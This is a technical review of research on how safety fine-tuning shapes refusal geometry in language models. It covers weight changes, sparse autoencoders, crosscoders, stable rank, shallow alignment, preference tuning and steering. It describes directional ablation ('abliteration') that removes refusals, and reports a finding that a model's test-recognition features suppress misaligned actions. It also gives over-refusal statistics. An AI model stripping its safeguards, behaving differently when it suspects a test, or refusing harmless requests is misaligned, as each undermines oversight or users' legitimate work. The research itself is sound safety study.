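In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), Jain, Lubana and colleagues had earlier looked for the change in the weights. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each input combined a task with an object, because a request to design something is harmless for a bicycle but not for a bomb. Once the models could follow instructions, the researchers trained them to answer every unsafe combination with the same "null" token. They compared SFT, DPO and unlearning, which lowers the probability of unwanted answers, and repeated some measurements on Llama 2 and Llama 3.

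They then subtracted the weights before safety training from those after it:

ΔW = W_after − W_before

In the first matrix of the MLP blocks near the end of the network, the weight change from safety training (ΔW) produced almost no output for safe inputs and much more for unsafe ones. The output for unsafe inputs lay mostly in directions that the weights before safety training (W_before) could not produce. Safety training had therefore added a new signal for unsafe inputs while leaving the processing of safe ones nearly unchanged. Increasing ΔW further separated the two groups more and made the SFT model more robust, without harming its performance on safe inputs.

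Jain and colleagues measured the null space of the transposed weight matrix, which contains the output directions at right angles to everything the matrix could produce before safety training. Summaries of this result can mislead. For example, *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) describes safety training as pushing unsafe inputs into the weights' null space, which normally means the inputs that the weights turn into zero. That would suggest that the model stops processing unsafe requests.

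The first MLP matrix usually has several times more outputs than inputs, so it can reach only part of the output space, and even a random weight change would have a large component in the directions it cannot reach. The comparison with ordinary instruction tuning is more informative, because its weight changes lay much less in those directions than the changes from safety training did.

Jain and colleagues also found that one direction came to account for about 62% of the variance among unsafe activations, against 12% among safe ones. The unsafe activations therefore vary mostly along one dimension, and the shared shift away from safe inputs can't explain this because the data were centred. But the model was trained to give the same one-token answer to every unsafe input, which makes such concentration likely. Real refusals vary more, and Labunets found that varied openings raise stable rank,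 which suggests that the figure would be lower for real refusals.

### Similar activations, different features

Activations before and after fine-tuning can have a high cosine similarity even if the representation of a concept has reversed. Suppose an activation moves from (10, 1) to (10, −1), where the first coordinate is a large component common to all prompts and the second represents refusal. The refusal coordinate has reversed, but the cosine similarity is still 99/101, or about 0.98. A difference in means between two sets of prompts avoids this problem because the common component cancels out.

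A sparse autoencoder can reveal such changes by rewriting an activation as a sum of a few learned features. Its encoder calculates a strength for every feature in a large dictionary and sets those below a threshold to zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds the results to a fixed offset. Researchers infer a feature's meaning from the text that activates it. In the example above, the offset could supply the constant 10, and two features could represent the positive and negative sides of the second coordinate. Their strengths would change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the cosine between these two vectors is zero.

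In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B IT on different tasks and passed activations from before and after training through the same sparse autoencoder. The model was already instruction-tuned, so the experiment measures a further round of SFT rather than the step from base to chat. After training on 2,000 examples of refusing harmful requests, the cosine similarity between before and after at layer 22 was 0.980 for the activations and 0.707 for the feature strengths. Training on logical inference gave 0.960 and 0.557. The gap was smaller at layer 7, where refusal training gave 0.998 and 0.898.

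Some of the lower similarity may come from the autoencoder, because a small movement across a threshold can switch a feature on or off. Chopra did not test whether random changes of the same size would lower the similarity as much. The results show that activation cosines can miss changes, but not that every changed feature affects the model's behaviour.

Refusal training changed activations mainly along a few dimensions early in the network and along more of them later. One direction accounted for 89% of the variance in these changes at layer 7, but the leading direction at layer 22 accounted for only 20%.

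Chopra also concludes that safety training affects early layers unusually strongly, because it flipped 30 features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. These counts are weak evidence because the procedure selects ten features for each direction of change that flips unusually many features, so the totals reflect three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The similarity scores instead show larger changes at layer 22.

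### Features that only seem new

A crosscoder extends the sparse autoencoder to two models at once. It calculates one shared strength fⱼ for each feature but learns a separate direction for each model, here bⱼ for the base model and cⱼ for the chat model:

base activation ≈ Σ fⱼbⱼ + offset, chat activation ≈ Σ fⱼcⱼ + offset

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that post-training often did not create the features for which bⱼ has a length of zero, even though these features contribute nothing to the base activation. The original crosscoder keeps its features sparse with a penalty of fⱼ(‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖), where ‖ ‖ means length. Suppose that both models represent a concept with a direction of length one. A single shared feature then has a penalty of f(1 + 1) = 2f. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature that always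 activate together have a combined penalty of f(1 + 0) + f(0 + 1), which is also 2f. Training can therefore split one shared concept into two features that each appear unique to one model. Minder and colleagues found such pairs pointing in exactly the same direction.

The penalty can also shrink bⱼ to zero when a concept is present but weaker in the base model. To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues measured how well each supposedly chat-only feature explained the base model's activations. In Gemma 2 2B, the original method found 3,176 of these features at the middle layer, and most failed the test. They then trained a crosscoder that keeps only the most active features in each batch and does not penalize the length of the directions. It found fewer chat-only features, but most of them passed.

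Several of the remaining features concern refusal. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, while another responds to offensive stereotypes but not to a question about building a bomb. This fits the evidence that refusal has both a shared direction and category-specific ones.

Minder and colleagues tested whether chat-only features affect behaviour by adding them to the base model's activations and running the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They compared the resulting next-token predictions with those of the unaltered chat model. Over nine tokens near the start of the answer, the more chat-specific half of the selected features closed 50% of the gap between the two sets of predictions, and the less specific half closed 6%. Using all the crosscoder's features closed 78% of the gap over those nine tokens but 59% over full answers, so the crosscoder misses much of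 what post-training changed.

About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly at template tokens, which mark the turns of a conversation. Copying the chat model's activations at those tokens alone worked at least as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the features. Post-training seems to have much of its effect at these tokens, which include the position where Zhao and colleagues found the decision to refuse.

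Even the improved crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has started to respond to different inputs. A refusal direction that the base model has but rarely uses could still look new, so refusal features that appear only in the chat model are compatible with the results of Kissane and colleagues. Comparisons between different developers' models have a similar limit. Anthropic found a feature controlling copyright refusals in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that was absent from the model it was compared with, but the method can't show whether deliberate training or something in the data produced it.

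### Tracking features during post-training

Developers can also compare training snapshots that outsiders never see. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a sparse autoencoder trained on the middle layer of one post-training snapshot. The researchers checked that it reconstructed activations from other snapshots equally well, then used it to compare an early post-training snapshot with the final model. They averaged each feature's activation over all tokens in a dataset and ranked the features by how much that average changed between the two.

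On one dataset of artificial scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, a feature for fake or suspicious content increased most, followed by one for refusals and cautious language. A feature for harmful "how to" requests had the fifth-largest increase. These measurements used only the prompts, so the model's own answers could not have caused the increases. Features for harmful, mystical-sounding AI personas and for jailbreak attempts describing misaligned AIs were among those that decreased notably. On ordinary chat prompts, the largest changes mostly concerned the format of the conversation, much as in the crosscoder study.

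Anthropic interprets the increase in features for fake and fictional content as evidence that the model had become better at recognising tests. When the researchers steered against these features and related vectors, misaligned actions rose from zero to at most 8–9% of 100 scenarios. Steering against ten random features of the same size produced no misaligned actions. The features therefore have some influence on behaviour, but the scenarios closely resembled ones used in training, so the increase in these features may partly reflect familiarity with that kind of prompt.

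Because the dictionary stayed fixed, the experiment measured how strongly the model used known directions, not how far those directions rotated. It could also have missed a new direction that the dictionary lacked. A method on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread starts with a dictionary for a base model and ordinary data, then retrains it after switching the model, the data or both. Comparing the results separates feature changes caused by the new weights from those caused by the new data.

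## Does training on refusals concentrate refusal in one direction?

Harmful requests cover thousands of subjects, but the refusals in the training data mostly begin with the same few words. This may explain why one direction dominates refusal. If one shift in the activations is enough to make a model begin with "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", then producing that shift for every harmful request is an easy way to fit most of the refusal data. If this explanation is right, training on refusals that begin in many different ways should spread refusal over more dimensions, and ablating a single direction should remove less of it.

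### How repeated openings could produce one direction

Labunets worked this hypothesis out for supervised fine-tuning. At the last layer, the model scores each token k in its vocabulary by the dot product of the activation with a learned vector wₖ, then converts the scores into probabilities pₖ. If the training answer begins with token t, the loss on that token is −log pₜ. The change in the activation that would reduce this loss fastest is

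wₜ − Σ pₖwₖ

This points towards wₜ, the vector for the correct token, and away from the average vector of the tokens the model currently expects. If every refusal begins with the same token, wₜ is the same for every prompt, so the changes share a direction unless the average vector varies a lot. If refusals begin with many different tokens, wₜ varies between prompts.

Stable rank can measure how repetitive the refusals' openings are. In a matrix with one row per refusal, each row has a 1 in the column for that refusal's first token and 0 everywhere else. The stable rank of this matrix is 1/f, where f is the share of refusals that have the most common first token. For 80 refusals, the stable rank is 1 if they all begin with "I" and 16 if they use 16 different first tokens five times each.

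Training adjusts weights that all prompts share, so real activations may not move as the formula suggests. To check this in OLMo 2 1B Instruct, an open model with 16 layers, Labunets took one small training step on each prompt, measured how the activations moved, and restored the weights. Steps that trained the model to begin its response with a refusal moved activations at layer 7 towards refusal, along the difference in means. Steps that trained it to begin with a compliant answer or a random English word moved them the other way.

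The main direction of movement at layer 7 matched the refusal direction only partially, with an average absolute cosine of 0.56. After Labunets subtracted the average movement, the remaining directions at that layer depended more on the set of prompts than on what the model was learning to write. The model had also finished its refusal training before the experiment began, so any step that made it more likely to refuse would probably act through the mechanism it already had. The result therefore doesn't show that training on first tokens created that mechanism.

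### Shallow alignment

The idea that refusal training mostly teaches a model how to begin its answer goes back to Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), who introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They gave 330 harmful instructions to two chat models. Llama 2 7B began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Since both of Llama's phrases start with "I", the stable rank of its first tokens was at most 1/0.961, or 1.04. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the later Llama 3.1 8B, where "I" opens most refusals and almost no compliant answers.

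When Qi and colleagues also made base models start their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model and from 85.4% to 1.0% in the Gemma model. These models had already learned in pretraining how such a sentence continues, so safety training could achieve a great deal just by making the opening more likely. The researchers also found that, along the same harmful answers, the chat and base models' predictions differed far more over the first few tokens than later on.

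They suggested that the training methods may explain this. People who write example answers don't normally begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal rarely writes the harmful beginnings that would be penalized. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a mathematical argument that later tokens produce only small gradients, because once a refusal has started, the rest of it is already likely.

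Alignment does not have to be shallow. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), staged preference training suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO at positions 20 to 100 of the answer. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current models as shallowly aligned, but it reports on a model trained to assess each request before answering. In that model, the effect of training was spread over the assessment and peaked near the decision.

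However, "shallow" refers to token positions in the answer, not to the number of dimensions refusal uses in activation space. A model could use five dimensions to choose its first token, or a single direction at every token of a long answer. Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in ordinary chat models. If training refusals repeat the same openings, one direction may be enough to fit the data, but a model could still learn several.

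### Varying how refusals begin

Labunets also tested whether more varied refusal openings spread the gradients across more directions, again in OLMo 2 1B Instruct. One experiment paired the same 80 harmful prompts with refusals drawn from a pool of 1 to 16 short phrases, each with a different first token. The stable rank of the gradients rose with pool size at every layer from 7 to 15. It levelled off quickly at the last layer but was about 2.3 times higher at layer 7. Labunets did not train the model on these pairs, so the experiment shows how the data affects the gradients but not what the model would learn.

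In the experiment with nine sets of prompts, more varied answer openings went with a higher stable rank of the activations. But Labunets sorted the prompts by the openings of the dataset's reference answers, and the model's own refusals were much less varied. The weights stayed the same, so the higher stable rank must come from differences between the prompts.

Labunets then fine-tuned separate copies of the model to refuse 40 chemistry questions. The questions were harmless, so the model did not refuse them before fine-tuning. Depending on the copy, the training refusals began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different tokens, each used equally often. Labunets trained each copy until it refused at least 60% of the questions, so that the copies had similar refusal rates before ablation. Labunets then measured stable rank and ablated the difference-in-means direction from layer 8.

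As the number of openings increased, stable rank rose, most clearly in the middle and late layers, and ablation removed fewer refusals. The size of the effect also depended on when Labunets measured it, because ablation worked best during a short period of training. At its most effective, ablation lowered the refusal rate on 40 questions by 55 percentage points (22 refusals) in the copy with 8 openings and by 37.5 points (15 refusals) in the copy with 16.

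This is the most direct evidence for the hypothesis, because the questions stayed the same and only the refusals changed. But the experiment was very small and used a model that could already refuse. Labunets computed each direction from the same prompts used to test it, and ablated only one direction at a time. If varied openings spread refusal over three directions, ablating all three might remove it just as completely.

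### Stable rank across the OLMo training stages

Labunets used 60 harmful prompts to compare the OLMo 2 1B base model with four later public checkpoints: SFT, DPO, an intermediate stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards (RLVR), and the final Instruct model. The base model rarely refused, and ablating the refusal direction had almost no effect on it. All four later checkpoints refused nearly every prompt. The direction was already present after SFT and closely matched the direction in the final model.

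The direction unsurprisingly appears when the model first imitates refusals, but the comparison can't show that the refusals' repeated openings caused it. Labunets warns that the training stages differ in their data, optimisation history and number of updates as well as their objectives. The order of training can also matter. When *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* trained models to refuse first for safety and then for lack of knowledge, their general ability fell substantially, whereas the reverse order preserved it.

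One result counts against using stable rank to predict how well refusal survives ablation. The SFT checkpoint and the later checkpoints had largely the same stable ranks across layers and closely aligned refusal directions, but ablation removed much less refusal from the SFT checkpoint. Something other than the number of dimensions must explain the difference. Further training might make later layers respond more strongly to the same direction, or the SFT model might have another route to refusal that the measurement doesn't capture.

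### Repetitive safety data and false refusals

If a model learns from refusal data to recognise superficial features of harmful requests, it could also refuse harmless ones. Liu, Zhou and colleagues linked repetitive data, activation geometry and false refusals in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (NeurIPS 2025). They measured variety by token entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is token i's share of all tokens in the answers. Entropy was 9.18 in safety answers and 12.05 in general ones. If these figures are in bits, the safety answers are as varied as text that uses about 580 tokens equally often, and the general answers as text that uses about 4,200.

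The figure of 9.18 comes from WildJailbreak, the most repetitive of three safety datasets. The other two had entropies of 10.05 and 11.11, so safety data was less varied in every case, but sometimes only slightly. Entropy also measures variety across whole answers, so it doesn't show whether a dataset has identical openings followed by varied explanations, or the reverse.

Liu and colleagues developed FlowLens, which pools the activations at each prompt's last token from every layer and applies principal component analysis to them. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.2 1B on 100,000 examples each, with different proportions of safety data, and compared each copy's third principal component with that of a copy trained without safety data.

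| Safety data | Cosine with the model trained without safety data | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 63% |
| 20% | 0.91 | 79% |
| 40% | 0.85 | 84% |
| 60% | 0.84 | 82% |
| 80% | 0.77 | 85% |
| 100% | 0.75 | 97% |

Liu and colleagues report that variance became more concentrated as the proportion of safety data increased. However, their scores are cosines between directions, which measure rotation (a cosine of 0.75 is an angle of 41°) rather than concentration. A single component can also rotate far while the subspace around it barely changes.

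Pooling the layers makes the result harder to connect to refusal. In Llama 3.2 1B, the average length of an activation vector grew from about 9 at the start of the network to 942 at the end. The late layers therefore account for most of the total variance, and the main components largely describe how activations change with depth. FlowLens might detect a disturbance caused by safety data without detecting the refusal direction.

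The experiment also varied the amount of safety data but not how repetitive it was. Training on more refusals could increase false refusals even if every refusal were worded differently. The false-refusal figures are puzzling too. A rate of 63% without any safety data is very high, and the table defines the measure as the "precision of rejecting benign prompts", which may not be an ordinary refusal rate.

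The proposed remedy adds a term to the training loss, called the variance concentration loss:

L = −(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / Σσⱼ²

The σ values are the singular values of the centred activations from a range of middle layers, and the fraction is the top-k energy share. Because of the minus sign, increasing this share lowers the loss, so the formula rewards concentration. The explanation beside the formula is consistent with this, but the abstract describes a penalty for excessive concentration.

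Whichever version they used, the 1B model's score on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, rose from 0.51 to 0.86, and its scores on tests of harmful requests also improved. But if training followed the printed formula, the model made fewer false refusals while its activations became more concentrated, which would contradict the claim that concentration causes false refusals.

### Longer refusals with reasons

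In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) changed the whole structure of the refusal. ("Abliteration" is directional ablation made permanent by editing the weights.) They paired 4,289 harmful prompts with extended refusals, which give a neutral overview of the topic, decline, and then give ethical reasons. They fine-tuned three chat models on these pairs mixed with 5,711 ordinary instructions. The table gives refusal rates on 550 harmful questions.

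| Model | Original | Original, ablated | Extended refusal | Extended refusal, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 20.7% | 100.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100.0% | 90.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100.0% | 96.7% |

Ablation also damaged the extended-refusal models' other abilities more than it damaged those of the original models. For example, 10.9% of the extended-refusal Llama model's answers became incoherent, compared with none of the ablated original's. Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that extended refusals distribute the safety signal across several dimensions and tie it more closely to the model's general abilities.

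For geometric evidence, they measured the distance between the average final-layer activations for harmful and harmless prompts, not the number of dimensions. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, ablation reduced this distance by 38% in the original model and by 13% in the extended-refusal model. Ablating the difference between the two averages at the final layer would have reduced the distance to zero, as in the two-dimensional example, but they ablated a direction chosen from any layer and token position for its effect on refusal. The smaller reduction in the extended-refusal model may mean only that the chosen direction matched the final-layer difference less well.

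The distance also doesn't explain which models refuse. After ablation, the averages for harmful and harmless prompts were 83 units apart in the original Llama model and 61 in the extended-refusal version, but the original refused 20.7% of harmful questions and the extended-refusal version refused 92.7%.

Training may have moved refusal to later tokens without spreading it over more dimensions, which would be a simpler explanation for at least part of the result. An ordinary refusal starts with the first token, so the model must already be set to refuse by the end of the prompt, where Abu Shairah and colleagues computed their directions. An extended refusal starts with an overview of the topic, and the model need not decline until several sentences later. Refusal could still be one-dimensional at that point, but a direction computed from the prompt might miss it.

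The study also lacks a comparison model trained on the same 4,289 prompts with short refusals, so some of the robustness may come from more refusal training alone. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *INSEP* that the study tested robustness only against difference-in-means ablation, and that safety judges tend to count evasive or degraded answers as safe. A neutral overview that never reached a refusal could therefore be counted as a refusal.

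### Does variety itself widen the geometry?

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) shows that the wording of refusals in training data can change a model's behaviour. Kim and Kim fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and the same 256 harmful prompts, varying only the answers to the harmful ones. When these answers were a standard refusal statement followed by an explanation, Llama 3.1 8B answered 40% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. Replacing the statement with 15 variants raised this to 55%, and removing it raised it to 65%. All three versions answered at most 6% of the harmful requests.

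A neutral opening, "Thank you for asking!", followed by the explanation gave 45%, close to the refusal statement's result. Repetition therefore seems to encourage over-refusal, whatever the repeated words mean. Kim and Kim also found that models trained with the refusal statement were more certain about their first token on harmful and harmful-sounding prompts. This fits the idea of a single simple switch, but they did not measure activation geometry or ablate any direction.

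*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) ablated refusal in versions of SmolLM2 1.7B pretrained on different data. It found that versions relying on a narrow refusal style were vulnerable, while those trained on several kinds of safety data held up better. These versions differed in more than the variety of their wording, so wording alone may not explain the result.

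Only Labunets varied the openings, kept the prompts fixed and measured the geometry after training. The higher stable rank in that study does not necessarily mean that the decision to refuse uses more dimensions, because the activation just before the answer also carries information about the next word. If a model begins its refusals in 16 ways, its late activations must differ between prompts for that reason alone. The weaker effect of ablation suggests that more than word choice had changed, but the difference was small.

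The result may also not carry over to large datasets. Labunets assigned openings without regard to the content of the questions, so nothing in a new question would indicate which opening to use. The best general strategy is to give all the openings similar probabilities for every question, and one shared shift towards all of their vectors could do that. The shifts need to differ between questions only if the model memorises which opening belongs to which question. Memorising them is feasible with 40 questions but much harder with 100,000.

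Varying the reasons for refusal might have a more lasting effect, because the model could predict the reason from the request. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found some evidence that reasons matter. Ablating a single safety direction nearly eliminated refusals in most safety categories, but models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety. A stronger test would train copies of the same base model on one large set of prompts, with refusals whose openings are identical, random or matched to the reason for refusal. It would then measure stable rank on new prompts and ablate several directions at once.

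## Does preference tuning shape refusal differently from imitation or reasoning training?

Unlike SFT, preference tuning shows a model a worse answer alongside the better one. For a harmful request, the worse answer might be one that complies. The model could learn to tell the two answers apart by strengthening the refusal direction that SFT would have produced, or by developing a different direction.

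### What the DPO and ORPO losses reward

DPO compares the model being trained, π, with a frozen reference copy, π_ref, which is usually the model after SFT. For a prompt x with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

L_DPO = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x))])

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can move from the reference. At the start, the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of a refusal and halves that of the compliant answer, the bracket becomes log 4 and the loss falls to 0.626. The loss would be the same if the refusal's probability stayed the same and the compliant answer's fell to a quarter of its starting value, so DPO can lower the loss just by making compliance less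 likely.

ORPO, which Hong, Lee and Thorne introduced in 2024, has no reference model. It adds a preference term to ordinary imitation:

L_ORPO = −log P(y⁺|x) − λ log σ(log(odds(y⁺|x)/odds(y⁻|x))), with odds = P/(1 − P)

P is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so an answer isn't penalized for being long. The first term is the SFT loss, and λ sets the weight of the second. With a small λ, ORPO should train the model much as SFT does, with some added pressure against the rejected answers.

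DPO's effect on activations depends on both the preferred and the rejected answers. The two answers share the same activation just before their first token, so the average vector in Labunets's formula for SFT cancels out, and the change in the activation that best reduces the loss points along w₊ − w₋, the difference between the two first tokens' vectors. This direction is the same for every pair if they all contrast "I" with "Sure", but it varies if the compliant answers begin in many ways, even when the refusals all begin the same way. So preference tuning could either concentrate refusal in fewer dimensions or spread it over more.

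### Toxicity and the steering-vector claim

Early studies of DPO's internal effects looked at toxicity rather than refusal. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai et al., 2024) studied GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. Each neuron in an MLP block has a fixed output vector vᵢ and a strength mᵢ that depends on the input, and the block adds the sum of all mᵢvᵢ to the residual stream. Lee and colleagues trained a toxicity probe and found neurons whose output vectors lay close to the probe's direction and promoted insults and swear words.

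They then applied DPO with pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, which lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights hardly changed, and all of them had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their old values. The toxic neurons were still there but activated less, because small changes to many neurons in earlier layers together shifted the residual stream away from the region that activates them.

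Most of those earlier neurons' output vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the shift, but they still contributed to it because inactive neurons in GPT-2 have slightly negative strengths, and multiplying by a negative strength reversed the change. When Lee and colleagues made seven of the toxic neurons easier to trigger, the score returned to 0.458. DPO had apparently bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text without removing it.

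In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) showed that lower activations in toxic neurons explain only a small part of the toxicity reduction from direct preference optimization (DPO). They gave the 256 most toxic neurons in the original model the average activations they had after DPO. This reproduced 24% of the reduction in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral 7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B. The rest came from small shifts across all MLP neurons. Just over half of the neurons moved the activations away from toxicity, and the others towards it.

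Toxicity reduction in these models is therefore distributed across components. Yang and colleagues scored every neuron by its contribution to a single probe direction, so their results don't show whether the reduction is also distributed across dimensions. *Alignment may be localized* reports that preference alignment in one model is concentrated in a few mid-layer circuits, so components may matter unequally elsewhere.

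Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim about dimensions in *D-STEER*, arguing that DPO in effect learns one steering vector. They measured how DPO shifted the final-layer activation for each prompt in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Most of these shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with their average. The second singular value of the matrix of shifts was typically less than a tenth of the first, so the second direction held less than 1% as much energy. Adding the steering vector to the original model's activations reduced toxicity, and subtracting it from the DPO model's activations almost restored the original behaviour.

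Raina and colleagues also offer a proof, but it yields the vector w₊ − w₋ for one pair of tokens, not one vector for all prompts, so the claim rests on their measurements. They do not centre the displacement matrix, so any shift common to all prompts, such as a change of tone, would dominate it. They also have no SFT model for comparison, so the pattern may not be specific to DPO. The reversal provides limited evidence too. If the subtracted vector is the average displacement, as in one of their definitions, subtracting it returns the final activations almost to their original values, so the model's predictions must also return close to the originals.

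The experiments measured toxicity and preference scores but not refusal. Adding the same shift to every prompt's activations would leave the refusal direction unchanged, because that direction is the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts. To make a model refuse selectively, training has to shift the two groups differently, as Jain and colleagues found that safety training does. Raina and colleagues' conclusion that DPO teaches models to behave but not to believe goes beyond their evidence, since they did not measure beliefs.

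### Three training methods on three base models

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, published in September 2026, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem compared imitation (SFT), preference tuning (ORPO) and reasoning-augmented fine-tuning. They applied each method to the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 3 8B, which gave nine models. The table shows how often each model answered harmful requests from StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, and how often it refused harmless requests from XSTest.

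| Base model | Training | StrongREJECT: harmful answers | WildJailbreak: harmful answers | XSTest: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 65.5% | 55.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama | SFT | 34.3% | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama | Reasoning | 6.7% | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| Llama | ORPO | 1.2% | 21.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma | None | 72.1% | 59.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemma | SFT | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| Gemma | Reasoning | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
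| Gemma | ORPO | 0.0% | 3.4% | 31.6% |
| Qwen | None | 33.3% | 51.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen | SFT | 7.4% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| Qwen | Reasoning | 4.3% | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| Qwen | ORPO | 3.8% | 18.8% | 32.0% |

ORPO gave the fewest harmful answers throughout, although its lead over reasoning training on StrongREJECT in Qwen was within the margin of error. SFT had the most over-refusal in every model. Reasoning training had the least in Gemma and Qwen, and almost eliminated it in Gemma.

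ORPO's advantage may come partly from its data. The SFT and reasoning models trained on 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so Nguyen and colleagues matched the safety prompts with a larger safety dataset, BeaverTails, which gave 11,179 prompts. They don't mention any ordinary instructions in this set. If it had none, the ORPO model trained on nearly three times as many safety prompts as the others, which could explain its low rate of harmful answers. But the extra safety prompts would probably also cause more over-refusal than SFT, and ORPO had less.

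### Which directions differ

Nguyen and colleagues computed the refusal direction at every layer as a difference in means over 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Training moved the direction away from the base model's in all three families. The SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than either was to the reasoning direction. In Gemma's late layers, for example, the cosine between the SFT and ORPO directions fell only from 0.80 to 0.72 (about 44°). Directions recomputed from resampled prompts generally had cosines above 0.9 with the originals, so sampling error doesn't explain a gap that large.

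SFT and reasoning-augmented fine-tuning used the same prompts, while ORPO used different ones. SFT's refusal direction was still closer to ORPO's than to the one from reasoning training, which makes this result more convincing. SFT and reasoning-augmented fine-tuning also apply the same loss to different answers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the training objective shapes refusal geometry, but their results suggest that the content of the answers matters more than the loss. It is unsurprising that SFT and ORPO gave similar directions, because ORPO's loss includes the SFT loss and its preference term had a weight of only 0.1.

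Reasoning training may produce a different direction because, as with extended refusals, the model no longer has to decide whether to refuse by the end of the prompt. The reasoning-trained Gemma model began its responses with reasoning for both harmful and harmless requests, so a direction taken from the end of the prompt might represent harmfulness more than refusal. This can't be the full explanation, because the reasoning-trained Llama model also had a different direction, even though it often refused direct harmful requests without any visible reasoning.

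The methods also produced different profiles across layers. Nguyen and colleagues divided the length of each difference in means by the average length of the activations at that layer. In Llama and Qwen, the SFT and ORPO values peaked between layers 22 and 30 and then declined, while the reasoning values rose gradually without a sharp peak. In Gemma, the ORPO value kept growing in the late layers.

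Nguyen and colleagues describe reasoning training as distributing refusal across layers instead of concentrating it in a few. The gradual rise in separation suggests that many layers contribute, but the separation could still lie along a single direction. They did not measure stable rank, principal angles or any other indicator of dimensionality.

### Which components matter

Nguyen and colleagues used activation patching, the technique behind Du and colleagues' causal tracing, to find the parts of the model that cause refusal. They replaced activations on a harmful prompt with those from a harmless one and measured the change in the model's preference for a refusal token over a compliant one. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the replacement had the same effect as switching the whole prompt. A negative score means the component had been suppressing refusal.

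Replacing the residual stream had the largest effect in the late layers of all nine models. This would be likely under any training method, since a late activation already contains nearly everything that determines the next token. The scores for individual attention heads and MLP blocks, which they measured only in the five most influential layers, are more informative:

- **Llama:** Under SFT, the largest effect came from one attention head that suppressed refusal (−0.33). Under reasoning training, the last MLP block dominated (+0.90), and under ORPO the effect was spread over several MLP blocks.
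- **Gemma:** Under both SFT and ORPO, all the tested components promoted refusal by similar amounts (+0.24 to +0.47). Reasoning training gave an uneven pattern, with one MLP block at −0.44 and another at +0.25, and attention heads close to zero.
- **Qwen:** MLP blocks dominated under every method, though the most influential one promoted refusal under SFT and ORPO and suppressed it under reasoning training (−0.36).

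Gemma's scores add up to far more than 1, so its components must overlap in their effects. This overlap resembles the redundancy that Siu and colleagues found in some chat models, and is equally weak evidence about dimensions. The scores for the reasoning models may also not be fully comparable with the others, because Nguyen and colleagues had to remove the reasoning from Gemma's and Qwen's output before they could classify an answer as a refusal.

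### Steering the trained models

Nguyen and colleagues then steered each model towards refusal at two sets of layers. "Recognition" layers were those where the normalised difference in means was longest, and "execution" layers were those where patching had the largest effect. The table gives results before steering and after steering at the highest strength. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test on which random guessing scores 25%.

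| Model | Layers | WildJailbreak: harmful answers | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, SFT | Recognition | 43.2% → 35.2% | 52.5% → 53.0% |
| Gemma, SFT | Execution | 43.2% → 39.6% | 53.5% → 55.5% |
| Gemma, reasoning | Recognition | 36.0% → 17.2% | 43.0% → 42.5% |
| Gemma, reasoning | Execution | 38.0% → 32.8% | 41.0% → 40.5% |
| Qwen, SFT | Recognition | 32.8% → 5.6% | 59.0% → 30.0% |
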